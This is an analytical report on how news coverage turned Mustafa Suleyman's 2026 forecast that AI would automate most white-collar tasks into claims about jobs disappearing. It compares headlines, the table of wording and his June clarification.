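# Tasks and jobs in the coverage of Mustafa Suleyman's 18-month automation prediction

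## What Suleyman said in February 2026

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, predicted in an interview with the Financial Times (FT) that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. Many news outlets reported this as a prediction that most white-collar jobs would soon disappear, and in June he replied that he had meant tasks (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). Whether the two predictions are the same depends partly on what "tasks" and "jobs" mean and partly on how work changes once machines do parts of it.

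A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a contract clause or reconciling an account. A job is a paid position that one person holds, made up of many tasks and the responsibility for their result. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as accountant, used to group workers in official statistics. Full automation means that a machine does an entire task without a person working on it. Augmentation means that a person still does the task with a machine's help, as when an accountant reconciling an account asks a chatbot to explain an odd entry and then corrects the ledger. Displacement means that workers lose jobs, or are not hired, because a machine does the work. A firm can automate a task without displacing anyone, for instance if the person who used to do it spends the time on something else, so a forecast that tasks will be automated is not necessarily a forecast that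 workers will be displaced.

### Suleyman's position at Microsoft

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google later bought, and joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business, including the Copilot assistant. In November 2025 he also began leading a new research team. The team's goal, according to Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, is to build very advanced AI that stays within limits and under human control. On Microsoft AI's website, Suleyman describes this as AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it".

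Suleyman had AI products to sell when he gave the interview. Copilot is one of the most widely used AI tools for work, as The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* points out. Microsoft was also preparing its own models. It had long relied on those of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but the two companies renegotiated their agreement in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported soon afterwards that Suleyman's division had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year. He told the FT that a Microsoft model would arrive "sometime this year", and he called what such models would become "professional-grade AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Microsoft expected professional-grade AGI to win it a large share of the business software market, according to TechSpot.

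So the prediction concerned a product that Suleyman hoped to sell to the employers of the people he named. Currier (2026), in a blog post on the interview, asked whether Microsoft was disinterested, since it charges for the tools. The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore also considered the forecast alongside Microsoft's industrial plans.

This is a reason to discount the date. It seems less useful for deciding between tasks and jobs, because a software company gains when customers believe its product will soon do most of the work, but can lose when the public believes the product will put them out of work. Suleyman also oversees the training of new models, so he plausibly knows more than most people about what the next ones will do, but his position gives him much less insight into how fast a law firm or an accounts department will reorganize around them.

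### The interview

The FT published the interview as an article and a video. The article, by reporter Melissa Heikkilä, was about Microsoft's pursuit of self-sufficiency in AI. In the video, which runs about 21 minutes and was posted on 12 February, Suleyman talked with the newspaper's editor, Roula Khalaf. The article probably came out a day before the video, since a news report that Currier excerpts gives the publication day as Wednesday, which was 11 February.

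The article opened with Microsoft's strategy of building powerful models of its own and depending less on OpenAI, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*. The video began with the same subject, judging by the topic-by-topic account in Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026). Suleyman then criticised rival laboratories for assuming that a superintelligence beyond human control was inevitable or even desirable. His forecast about white-collar work came in the part of the conversation about what the various terms for advanced AI mean.

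Accounts differ on the exact question Suleyman was answering. Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* reports that he was responding to a question about achieving AGI. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job* reports that the conversation had turned to "artificial capable intelligence", a term Suleyman coined for a stage between today's language models and AGI. In both accounts, the subject was what machines would be able to do and when, and neither reports Khalaf asking how many people would be out of work.

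His answer concerned the second of three stages he expected in AI. The first was artificial capable intelligence, which is tested by giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can invent a product, build a business around it and turn the money into $1 million. Stellar Moments reports that he expected models to pass within the year. The second was professional-grade AGI, a system that can do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day, which he expected in 12 to 18 months. The third, "organisational AGI", would follow in two or three years and consist of teams of such systems that could run a large institution. Even these would "seek input from humans", according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft’s head of AI says office workers will be obsolete by 2026*.

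The same article reports that the FT asked Suleyman about his 2023 prediction that hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, would be largely gone by 2025. He stood by it, saying they had been "largely eliminated", but granted that errors remained. TechFinitive doubted that most users would agree. "Largely", like "most", is vague enough that a forecaster and his critics can judge the same record differently.

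### The wording of the prediction

Suleyman made the core of his prediction in two consecutive sentences, which The Decoder quotes in full. In the first, he said he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". In the second, he described white-collar work as work "where you're sitting down at a computer", listed the four occupations, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI". He gave a deadline of "within the next 12 to 18 months".

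The first sentence is about performance. A machine reaches human level on a task when its work is as good as a person's, but Suleyman did not specify which person, and a newly qualified accountant and a senior partner set very different standards. "Most, if not all" also covers a wide range. If an occupation has 20 tasks, 11 would satisfy "most", and reaching human level on all 20 may well eliminate an occupation that reaching it on 11 would only change.

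Suleyman's second sentence is about automation rather than performance, and it omits "if not all." Taken literally, he allowed that AI might match people on every professional task but predicted only that most would be automated, which would leave some white-collar tasks with people at the end of the 18 months. This was a spoken answer, so its exact wording should not be given too much weight.

The remark about computers can also be read in two ways. Suleyman may have been describing white-collar work in general as work that people do at a desk, or he may have been limiting his claim to the part they do on a screen, which is how Fortune (2026) paraphrased him. On the narrower reading, the claim does not cover a lawyer's court appearances or a project manager's conversations on a building site, and "most of those tasks" means most of the on-screen tasks.

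It is also unclear whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the time they take or what clients pay for. In a hypothetical job at a small accounting practice, with 20 tasks and a 40-hour week, AI fully automates 12 short tasks, such as sorting receipts, chasing missing invoices and filling in standard forms. The other eight, which include advising clients and resolving disputed entries, are long, and clients pay mainly for them.

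| Measure | The 12 automated tasks | The 8 remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 60% | 40% |
| Working time | 35% (14 hours) | 65% (26 hours) |
| Fees earned | 20% | 80% |

Measured by the number of tasks, the prediction has come true for this job, because AI has automated most of them. Measured by working time it has failed, and measured by value it has failed badly. The accountant still does 26 hours of the old work each week and has 14 hours free, which could go to more clients or be cut from the contract. The percentage of tasks automated also depends on how the job is divided into tasks. Listing "handle client paperwork" as one task instead of five would give a different percentage for the same working week.

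"Most" could also mean most tasks in each job or most tasks across all jobs combined. Suppose that four occupations have 20 tasks each, and that AI automates 19 in the first, 17 in the second, five in the third and four in the fourth. AI has then automated 45 of the 80 tasks, or 56%, but the third and fourth occupations each keep at least three quarters of their tasks. Since Suleyman listed lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, a listener could reasonably take him to mean most tasks in each, but the wording fits either reading.

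The most ambiguous part of the prediction is "will be fully automated". In ordinary English, this means that by August 2027 machines will be doing the tasks in workplaces and people will have stopped. The context suggests a weaker claim, that machines will be able to do them. The sentence before it is about performance, and the rung of the ladder it belongs to is defined by what a system can achieve. Tests of AI on samples of professional work could confirm the weaker claim even if most offices carried on much as before. Confirming the stronger one would mean finding the tasks running without people inside firms, which requires that employers have bought the systems, connected them to their records and accepted liability for mistakes. On balance, the weaker reading fits the conversation better, but the stronger one is closer to the wording, so it was reasonable to take Suleyman literally.

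The FT, which conducted the interview, stayed close to that sentence when it promoted the video. Its post on X, which TechSpot reproduces, said that Suleyman would explain why "most of the tasks accountants, lawyers and other professionals currently undertake" would be fully automated by AI in 12 to 18 months. The post kept "most" and "tasks", and did not present the forecast as one about jobs. It also added "currently undertake", which limits the forecast to tasks that already exist. But it dropped two of Suleyman's qualifications. It left out the mention of computers, and it left out the "I think" that opens his first sentence, so it treated the forecast as a fact to be explained.

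### What he said about employment

Suleyman pointed to software engineering as evidence that the change had begun. He said that developers already used "AI-assisted coding for the vast majority of their code production". According to Stellar Moments, developers' work had shifted to reviewing code, designing the structure of programs and debugging.

Suleyman's software engineering example is an odd one for full automation, because "AI-assisted" describes augmentation and the engineers he describes are still working. Whether the example supports his forecast depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If the task is "write this function", an AI that produces the code on request has automated it, and reviewing the code is a separate task that has grown. But a person still does part of the work if the task is "deliver a function that works", and the AI has only helped. TechFinitive made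 a similar objection, that debugging, designing and putting software into production are major parts of an engineer's work, so even in Suleyman's own example AI does some of the occupation and people do the rest.

He described medicine similarly. Diagnosis would become "a largely solved problem", with a model reading the whole patient record, and doctors would focus on giving the right care at the right time and on emotional support. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) observed that patient care is surely a doctor's most fundamental professional task already. In both examples, machines take over a large and skilled part of the work, and people keep their occupation with a different mix of tasks.

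The remarks these outlets quote from the interview include no figure for job losses and no forecast of unemployment. TechSpot did paraphrase him as saying that almost everyone whose job involves a computer could be at risk, but the two remarks it quotes in full are about how easy new AI models will be to make and Microsoft's decision to pursue self-sufficiency. Suleyman's prediction was about tasks, whereas Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs in one to five years, according to The Decoder.

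Suleyman had discussed employment three months earlier on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast. The summary that The Singju Post printed with its transcript lists both how close AI was to human level on most knowledge tasks and the prospect of structural unemployment by 2050, meaning joblessness that persists even after the economy recovers. The gap between 2050 and his 18-month prediction suggests that he thought of the two subjects separately, though listeners to the FT interview had no way of knowing this.

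### The forecast window

Twelve to eighteen months from the interview is February to August 2027, a period that has not begun as of December 2026. Because Suleyman said "within", earlier automation would also fit the forecast. He can be clearly wrong only after August 2027.

Suleyman restated the forecast in different terms on 7 December 2026, telling a Fortune conference in San Francisco that models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge work tasks, "likely in '27, but certainly by '28". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, called this slightly looser than the February version. It is looser on quantity and timing, because "many" is easier to satisfy than "most" and the outer date has moved from August 2027 into 2028. But it sets a higher standard for performance, since models now have to do better than people, and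 in February they only had to equal them. Suleyman also did not use the words "fully automated" in the new version, which forecasts what models will be able to do and does not address whether offices will have handed the work over.

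## How news reports replaced “tasks” with “jobs”

Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks. Within a week, many outlets were reporting that it would replace most or all white-collar jobs. Several of them quoted his sentence correctly a few lines below a headline about jobs being replaced, so mishearing does not explain the change.

### The first reports

Several outlets relied on an article in the business magazine Fortune. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported the interview on 13 February, under a headline that gave 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI". Angelo was more careful in the article's text, writing that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer", which is close to what Suleyman said. But Angelo also wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were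 "out of luck", and broke Suleyman's statement into short quotations joined by paraphrase. The phrase "most of those tasks" does not appear in the article, so anyone working only from Fortune could not have quoted it.

Two outlets that drew on Fortune over the next week left it out. On 17 February the technology forum Slashdot posted a short summary of the article, *Microsoft's AI Chief Says All White-Collar Desk Work Will Be Automated* (2026), with "all" in the headline and "most work" in the text. Three days later the Los Angeles radio station KFI AM 640 published *Bill Handel* (2026), which credits Fortune and Tom's Hardware. Its headline was about "AI carnage" coming for white-collar jobs, and its first sentence included the phrase "nearly all white-collar work".

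Fortune itself went further on 21 February, when Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *You have 18 months to figure out your office job* that Suleyman's timetable would put "anyone looking at a computer for a living" out of work in 18 months. The article was mainly about a software executive who thought office jobs would survive, so the extreme version of Suleyman's forecast gave the executive something to argue against.

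Other outlets had the full sentence and quoted it correctly, but still worded their headlines or opening lines differently. Chai, in *Microsoft AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence Will Do Most White-Collar Work*, quoted it from Business Insider just after writing that AI would "replace white-collar workers". That report ran in the Western Journal, a conservative American news site. TweakTown's *Microsoft's AI boss says AI could replace all white-collar jobs* lists Business Insider and the video as its sources. The Pakistani broadcaster ARY News ran the quotation under the headline *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026).

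Tom's Hardware is the oddest case because it gave three different forecasts within a few lines. Its headline combined "every white-collar job" with a correct quotation about "professional tasks", and its first sentence used "most white-collar work". TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance* has a similar mixture, with "most white-collar work" in the headline, "job roles" in the opening sentence and "tasks" in the quotation. TechSpot opened with "most white-collar jobs" and then reproduced the Financial Times's post on X, which used "most of the tasks". Notebookcheck's *AI could automate most white-collar jobs within 18 months* attributed the forecast in its headline to "top tech CEOs" in general and did not print Suleyman's sentence.

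A few outlets changed Suleyman's words inside the quotation, a more serious fault than a loose headline. Ganguly, writing for the business site Startuppedia, began the quotation with "White-collar jobs", but Suleyman had said "white-collar work". BOL News' *Could AI replace white-collar jobs in just 18 months* quotes him as saying that "white-collar positions" would "soon be largely managed by AI", which does not match the sentence other outlets took from the video. This wording may have started as a paraphrase that someone later put in quotation marks.

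Some reports kept the word "tasks". The Decoder used it in its headline and put "Most" in quotation marks, although it opened the article by announcing the end of "traditional white-collar work". Particle's news digest, *Microsoft's AI Chief Predicts Most White-Collar Tasks Will Be Automated*, used "most" and "tasks" in both headline and text. Futurism avoided the word but kept the meaning, telling office workers that AI would soon automate "most of what you do at your cozy desk jobs". That wording is as lively as any of the headlines about vanishing jobs, so the need to attract readers does not fully explain the change from "tasks" to "jobs".

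### The second wave in May

On 16 May Fortune republished the article with revised text, a new date and the same headline. Angelo now described the conversation with the Financial Times as "earlier this year" instead of "recent". The new version replaced a count of AI-related job cuts in 2025 with one for 2026 so far, and added that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had "recently changed his tune" about job losses. Fortune also added a closing paragraph saying that the forecast had not held up well over three months, and a note at the end saying that it had published a version in February.

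On 16 May, the 18-month figure was still in the headline, although at most 15 months of Suleyman's forecast remained. A reader counting forward from that date would have arrived at November 2027, three months after the forecast window closes. At one point, probably in mid-May, the story topped the list of trending articles that the magazine displayed beside older pieces such as Fortune's *Microsoft AI boss Suleyman opens up about his peers* (2025).

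The Irish Examiner reprinted a shortened form of the May version under the headline *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*. The headline includes neither "all" nor "most", and "white-collar work" on its own reads much like all of it. The editors cut some of the evidence, including the count of job cuts and a study in which AI slowed programmers down, but kept the line about graduates being out of luck.

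Elsewhere the story passed from one outlet to the next:

1. The Financial Times recorded Suleyman saying that AI would fully automate "most of those tasks".
2. Fortune made this "all white-collar work" in its headline.
3. Windows Central's *Microsoft's head of AI says white‑collar jobs could vanish*, which credits Fortune, reported that AI was 18 months from automating white-collar jobs, "leaving professionals without work".
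4. Windows Report's *Microsoft AI CEO Says Most White-Collar Jobs Could Be Automated* credits Windows Central.

Windows Central had gone back for the full quotation and printed it prominently. Windows Report did not, so its readers got a fourth-hand forecast with no way to check it. Its article strengthened Suleyman's claim about jobs but weakened his claim about machines. It said AI would reach human level on "many" tasks, where he had said "most, if not all", and it used "may" where he had said "going to".

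The human resources site People Matters also cited Fortune. Its headline puts the words "Most office jobs will be automated" in quotation marks and attributes them to Suleyman, although he did not say them. Headline writers often use quotation marks for a summary of someone's view, but readers can't tell these summaries from real quotations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, also recorded the prediction in its monitor of news about harm from AI. The monitor separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm could plausibly follow. The entry's headline, *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs*, uses "jobs". Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, mentions "professional tasks" in one sentence and the automation of "roles" in the next. To explain why the prediction is classed as a hazard,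 another AI-generated passage cites possible job displacement and "early signs of job cuts". Suleyman had forecast neither in the interview, so the classification depends on an inference that news reports had added. The OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views, but researchers who count the monitor's hazards would still include this altered version of a software executive's opinion.

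Michael Davis, a research fellow in law, wrote for UTS on 22 May that the prediction was "getting another run" that week, and calculated that 9 to 15 months remained. Davis compared the revival to tabloid stories about giant sharks and called it "metaslop", meaning poor-quality content about AI. Yet Davis opened the article by giving people 12 to 18 months before "our jobs are completely absorbed by AI", and only later described the tasks as routine computer work such as filling in spreadsheets. The jobs version had by then become the usual way to refer to the forecast, even for someone who knew what it covered.

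### The wording compared

The table gives the wording of 20 reports. It uses the headline except where it names another part of the article.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Noun | Quantity | Verb | Does the article quote Suleyman's sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's own words | 12 February | tasks | most | will be fully automated | – |
| The Decoder | undated | tasks | most | will be automated | Yes |
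| Particle | undated | tasks | most | will be automated | No, but the paraphrase has "tasks" |
| Futurism (first lines) | February | what you do | most | will be automated | Yes |
| Angelo | 13 February, again 16 May | work | all | to be automated | In part |
| ARY News | 14 February | work | none given | end | Yes |
| Slashdot | 17 February | desk work | all | will be automated | In part |
| TechRadar | undated | work | most | will replace | Yes |
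| Chai | undated | work | most | will do | Yes |
| Notebookcheck | 17 February | jobs | most | could automate | No |
| KFI AM 640 | 20 February | jobs | none given | carnage is coming for | No |
| Tom's Hardware | by 20 February | jobs | every | can replace | Yes |
| TechSpot (first lines) | undated | jobs | most | will replace | No, but it reproduces the FT's post |
| Ganguly | undated | jobs | most | would replace | Altered |
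| BOL News | undated | jobs | none given | could replace | Different words |
| TweakTown | undated | jobs | all | could replace | Yes |
| Windows Central | probably May | jobs | none given | could vanish | Yes |
| Windows Report | probably May | jobs | most | could be automated | No |
| People Matters | probably May | office jobs | most | will be automated | In part |
| Lichtenberg (in the text) | 21 February | people | anyone | will be out of work | No |
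| CXM | May | workers | none given | will replace | In part |

Eight of the 20 reports quote Suleyman's sentence in full, disregarding any omitted "you know". Three of those eight use "work" at the top, and three use "jobs".

These reports are a selection, not a random sample. They show that writers replaced "tasks" with "jobs", and how, but the ten rows with "jobs" do not mean that half of all coverage used that word. The rows are also not independent, since several outlets copied from Fortune or from one another. The dated reports run from 13 February to 16 May.

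### What each change did to the meaning

The change from "tasks" to "work" is the easiest to defend. Suleyman himself said "white-collar work" at the start of the same sentence, and a headline writer shortening it could easily have kept the first noun and dropped the second. The share of tasks automated can still differ from the share of work, as in the hypothetical accounting job above, where AI automated most of the tasks but only 35% of the working hours. "Work" can also refer to either what people do or whether they are employed, so a writer can go from "automate most work" to "out of work" without seeming to change the subject.

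Going from "work" to "jobs" is a bigger step. Suppose an office has 100 jobs of 20 tasks each, and AI fully automates 15 tasks in every job. It has automated 1,500 of the 2,000 tasks, or 75%, but has not completely taken over any job. If AI instead takes over 51 of the jobs completely and leaves the other 49 alone, it automates 1,020 tasks, or 51%. Automating most of this office's jobs therefore requires automating most of its tasks, but the reverse is not true, so the reports that changed the noun replaced a weaker claim with a stronger one. In the first case, the employer might well decide that 100 people are too many for the remaining 500 tasks, but that would be a further staffing decision, which Suleyman had not predicted.

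The use of "jobs" in headlines is somewhat defensible. In everyday English, a machine that can "do a lawyer's job" can do what lawyers do, and readers may take "AI could automate most white-collar jobs" in this sense. "Vanish" and "out of work" cannot be read that way. The choice of wording also affected how outlets handled Suleyman's later explanation. Okemwa, who had written the Windows Central article about vanishing jobs, reported in June that Suleyman "backtracks", and *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) also treated his comments as a retreat.

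The change from "most" to "all" probably distorted Suleyman's forecast more than either change of noun. If AI automates most of a job's tasks, the rest may be enough to keep a person employed, but automating all of them is almost the same as eliminating the job. Fortune's "all white-collar work" is therefore further from the forecast than it looks, and arguably further than a headline with "most white-collar jobs".

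The "all" seems to have come from Suleyman's sentence about human-level performance, in which he said "most, if not all". In his sentence about automation, he said only "most". ARY News combined the two, reporting that AI would automate "most, if not all, white-collar tasks". TweakTown put "all white-collar job tasks" in its subheading, directly before a quotation from Suleyman that begins "fully automated by an AI", which makes the added "all" seem part of what he said. The financial news service Deep News, in *Microsoft Executive Predicts AI Will Replace All Desk Jobs Within 18 Months*, attributed to Suleyman the claim that AI would automate "all computer-based work".

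Outlets also changed the verbs, making the prediction stronger in some reports and weaker in others. Suleyman said "will" but may have been predicting only what machines would be able to do. Outlets that wrote "can" or "could" softened his wording but perhaps came closer to his meaning. TechRadar used both versions, with "will replace" in the headline and "be able to replace" in the first sentence. These are quite different forecasts, because a system able to replace an accountant doesn't replace anyone until an employer buys it and dismisses someone. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Issues 18-Month Warning for Office Workers* described him as speaking with "no caveats worth mentioning", although he had qualified the prediction with "I think" and "most".

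"Replace" also differs from "automate". People automate work, but they usually replace a person or a position, so "replace" suggests that workers will be displaced even when its object is still "work". Several headlines therefore both hedged and enlarged the claim. "Could replace all white-collar jobs" is less certain than what Suleyman said, but it describes a far larger event. The "could" does not make up for this, since readers may remember the event better than the probability.

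### What some readers made of it

The Slashdot discussion is a small, unrepresentative sample of how people understood the story. The headline there referred to "all white-collar desk work", and the summary referred to "most work involving" sitting at a computer. Neither mentioned jobs. But one of the first commenters asked whether Suleyman really thought AI would "replace ALL white collar jobs", and another said the prediction covered "all office jobs", which would be more than half the workforce. Both commenters followed the headline's "all" rather than the summary's "most", and added "jobs" themselves.

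This suggests that journalists were not the only ones who inferred "jobs" from "tasks". Some people will hear "jobs" when told that a machine is about to do all the work, whatever word the headline uses. But people who comment on a technology forum are more opinionated than most readers, so their comments cannot show what the wider public remembered.

Another commenter raised an objection that did not depend on whether the prediction said "tasks" or "jobs". Most companies, this person wrote, cannot upgrade their business management software in 12 to 18 months, so it was absurd to expect them to install AI throughout their offices in that time. This counts against the claim that offices will have handed over their tasks by August 2027, but not against the claim that machines will be capable of doing them.

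### The political reaction

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said within days that the prediction would be an "economic earthquake" if it proved correct, ARY News reported on 14 February. He also repeated the call he first made in December for a moratorium on new AI data centres.

Sanders later used the forecast in a Fox News opinion article, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*. He wrote that, according to Suleyman, most white-collar work "will be fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months. The quoted words and "most" are accurate, but Sanders changed "tasks" to "work" outside the quotation marks. The change is slight compared with most of the headlines. The context matters more, because Sanders had just told readers that there was "a good chance" AI would take their job, and he went on to argue that the owners of AI companies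 want to replace workers altogether.

Sanders shortened the quotation further in a post on X, which The American Bazaar reproduced. He placed it between a remark attributed to Elon Musk, that AI and robots "will replace all jobs", and Amodei's description of AI as a general substitute for human labour. He concluded that Congress "must act NOW to protect American workers". Next to those statements, almost anyone would take Suleyman's words as a forecast of mass unemployment.

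In the political coverage, a journalist worded the prediction more strongly than Sanders, who had kept the word "most". Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, covered a press conference that Sanders held with the heads of several large unions, including the AFL-CIO and the United Auto Workers. As background, Shapero wrote in The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, that Suleyman had suggested AI "could replace all white-collar work in 18 months".

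The difference between tasks and jobs matters more for some of Sanders's proposals than for others. He wants to stop the construction of data centres until there are strong safeguards, largely because he expects AI to put millions of people out of work. A forecast about tasks supports this only with a further argument that the jobs will go too. His proposal for a much shorter working week with no loss of pay fits the original forecast rather well, because if AI takes over most of people's tasks and they keep their jobs, somebody has to decide who gets the hours it frees.

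### Layoffs as confirmation

By May some writers were treating layoffs at technology companies as a sign that Suleyman had been right. CXM's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says AI Will Replace White-Collar Workers in 18 Months* suggested that the headlines had returned because the prediction, "on the face of it", appeared to be coming true. Meta was about to cut 8,000 jobs, and the network equipment maker Cisco was cutting nearly 4,000 despite record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion. Tech Jacks Solutions cited the prediction alongside a reported 92,000 technology layoffs in the first five months of 2026, but warned that it had not verified that figure.

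Layoffs are weak evidence of whether AI can do most of what an accountant does at a computer. A company can dismiss thousands of people without automating any of their tasks, by closing a product or giving the same work to fewer staff. But once news reports had turned the prediction into one about jobs, every round of layoffs looked like evidence for it.

CXM's details do not fit even the jobs version very well. It says that Cisco was moving money into chips, security and AI infrastructure, and concludes that jobs were going "because the investment is going elsewhere". On this account, Cisco was cutting staff to pay for AI, not because AI was doing their work. The cuts at Meta were to fall on recruiting, sales, middle management and some product roles, a list that names none of Suleyman's four occupations. CXM also quotes Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who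 thought that too many leaders "make AI the scapegoat" for decisions they had taken for other reasons.

Notebookcheck had made the same connection in February, and its examples included 3,600 job cuts that Meta announced in 2025. Those cuts came a year before the interview, so they could be part of the background to Suleyman's forecast but could not show that it had come true.

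## Suleyman's June clarification and the dispute over it

By early June 2026, the jobs version of Suleyman's forecast had been circulating for almost four months. On 8 June, Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, read the February sentence back to him and asked whether it was still his timeline. Suleyman replied that he had meant tasks, not jobs. Some outlets treated the reply as a correction of other people's mistake and others treated it as a retreat, and both readings have some merit.

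### The exchange on Decoder

According to the transcript in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Patel argued that consumers got too little from AI to justify its costs, and Suleyman answered with Microsoft's plans for healthcare. Patel then said he knew a smart person with a "vastly more aggressive approach", meaning Suleyman four months earlier, and read out the prediction about white-collar tasks. Patel took it to imply that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers "will not have jobs" in a year's time.

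Suleyman immediately objected that he had said "tasks", which "does not mean jobs". He said labour economics had a taxonomy of the components of a role, such as sending an email, having a conversation with a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. AI would do more and more of these, he said, but that "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all". He expected people to spend less time on menial administration and more on work that needs creativity and judgement. He added that earlier labour-saving technology had made everyone busier, and he called the confusion between jobs and tasks "a natural misunderstanding".

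Suleyman then began to raise a harder question, about what work would look like in five to 15 years. Patel declined to take it up and returned to the wording of the prediction. He said the sentence made no distinction between tasks and sub-tasks. It was about "white-collar work", and its examples were whole occupations.

But Patel's question had changed from whether lawyers would have jobs to whether being a lawyer would "look totally different" within a year because AI agents, systems that carry out work on their own, would be doing what lawyers do now. Suleyman could have said yes without conceding that lawyers would lose their jobs, since an occupation can change completely and still employ people. Instead he repeated that tasks are the components of jobs, and said the point was "maybe too nuanced even for the Financial Times".

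In the same answer he conceded that the longer term was "going to be challenging" and that people would automate "more and more of this work, tasks, jobs, roles", whether it took a few years, a decade or 20 years. He had just insisted that a job is not a task, but he included both in what would be automated. So on his own account the distinction is partly one of timing, with most tasks automated soon and jobs later, at a date he did not give.

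Patel had asked about the timeline twice. Suleyman neither repeated the 12 to 18 months nor withdrew them.

### Whether people misread him

The wording supports Suleyman. He did say "tasks" in February, the distinction between tasks and jobs is standard in labour economics, and his examples at the time were software engineers and doctors who keep their occupations while their work changes. Patel's inference also does not follow from the sentence. Headline writers had made the same inference in February, and Patel made it immediately after reading out the word "tasks".

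Other people in the industry also distinguish between tasks and jobs. Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* had a subheading about tasks getting easier to automate while jobs were not. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, had made a similar argument to the newsletter a week earlier.

The complaint about the Financial Times, however, was misdirected. The Verge's episode page, *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (2026), links to the newspaper's own item, whose title includes "18 months until white-collar tasks automated by AI". That title omits "most" but keeps "tasks". Fortune and later outlets replaced the word "tasks", so the journalists who had spoken to Suleyman seem to have understood him.

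Suleyman also gave a good example of the distinction earlier in the interview, without presenting it as one. When Patel asked how he judged that chatbots had reached human level, he described a daily briefing that his AI assistant compiles from messages and documents, with suggested actions, and said it was better than what his chief of staff can produce. If so, AI can now do one of the chief of staff's tasks, though Suleyman still has a chief of staff.

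### Whether he retreated

The same example counts against him, because analysing a day's correspondence and deciding what to do about it is not menial administration. Most of the work covered by his February prediction isn't either. "Most, if not all, professional tasks" has to include the preparation of accounts, as well as the legal research and contract drafting that lawyers train for years to do. Suppose a lawyer works 45 hours a week and spends 12 of them on email, internal conversations and slides. Automating all 12 hours would cover just over a quarter of the lawyer's working time, far less than the "most" he predicted.

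He also changed his vocabulary. In June he said AI would automate "sub-tasks", a word that suggests something smaller than a task and does not appear in the February prediction. He did not have to explain how emails and slides fit with "most, if not all", because Patel read out only the second of the two February sentences. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, later quoted the sentence Patel had left out, in a post about AI leaders who were "pulling back from automation discourse". Newport went on to describe the changes made by two leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

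Suleyman did not retreat from his claims about what AI will be able to do. Patel, who has a background in law, had argued that progress in coding might not carry over to legal work, since a computer can check at once whether code runs but a lawyer finds out about a mistake from a judge. Suleyman was "not so sure". He said that good code also depends on judgements that no computer can check, and that the models had improved at it anyway. He was therefore defending AI's prospects in work that needs judgement shortly before he described judgement as the part of work left to people.

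His critics can also point to his silence. The Decoder interview came 116 days after the FT posted its video. During that time Fortune published its "all white-collar work" headline twice, and neither the OECD's entry on the prediction nor UTS's 22 May article mentions a correction. On the day of the podcast, *You need to give them identities* (Okemwa, 2026) still introduced Suleyman as the Microsoft executive who "said the tech would take white-collar jobs". None of the reports on the June interview refers to an earlier correction, so the charge that he let the jobs version stand for four months appears true, though he may have objected somewhere that few people noticed.

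Suleyman's delay in correcting the jobs version is weak evidence about what he meant. Executives don't usually correct headlines, and an accurate version was already available in Fortune, where Angelo (2026) described the forecast in April as one about "most tasks of the entire white-collar workforce". But Suleyman runs a large division of one of the world's biggest companies and could have corrected the record at any time. He did so only when an interviewer brought it up, which suggests that the jobs version did not bother him very much.

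Suleyman was right that he had predicted the automation of tasks, not the disappearance of most white-collar jobs. But his clarification was misleading about the scope of that prediction, which went well beyond automating email.

### "Walks back" and "clarifies"

The verbs journalists used for Suleyman's June statement implied different readings of his February one. "Walks back" implies that he had predicted job losses, while "clarifies" implies that he had not. The wording "says he meant tasks, not jobs" would have left the question open.

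The Verge, which had hosted Suleyman on its podcast, took the harsher view of him. In *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work*, Roth (2026) began by saying that Suleyman was walking back a statement about "AI automating jobs", and then quoted the statement, which is about tasks. Roth also summarised the new position as AI helping workers to complete tasks, which is augmentation, whereas Suleyman had said that machines would automate the sub-tasks. Roth thus exaggerated the difference between the two claims by overstating the February one and understating the June one.

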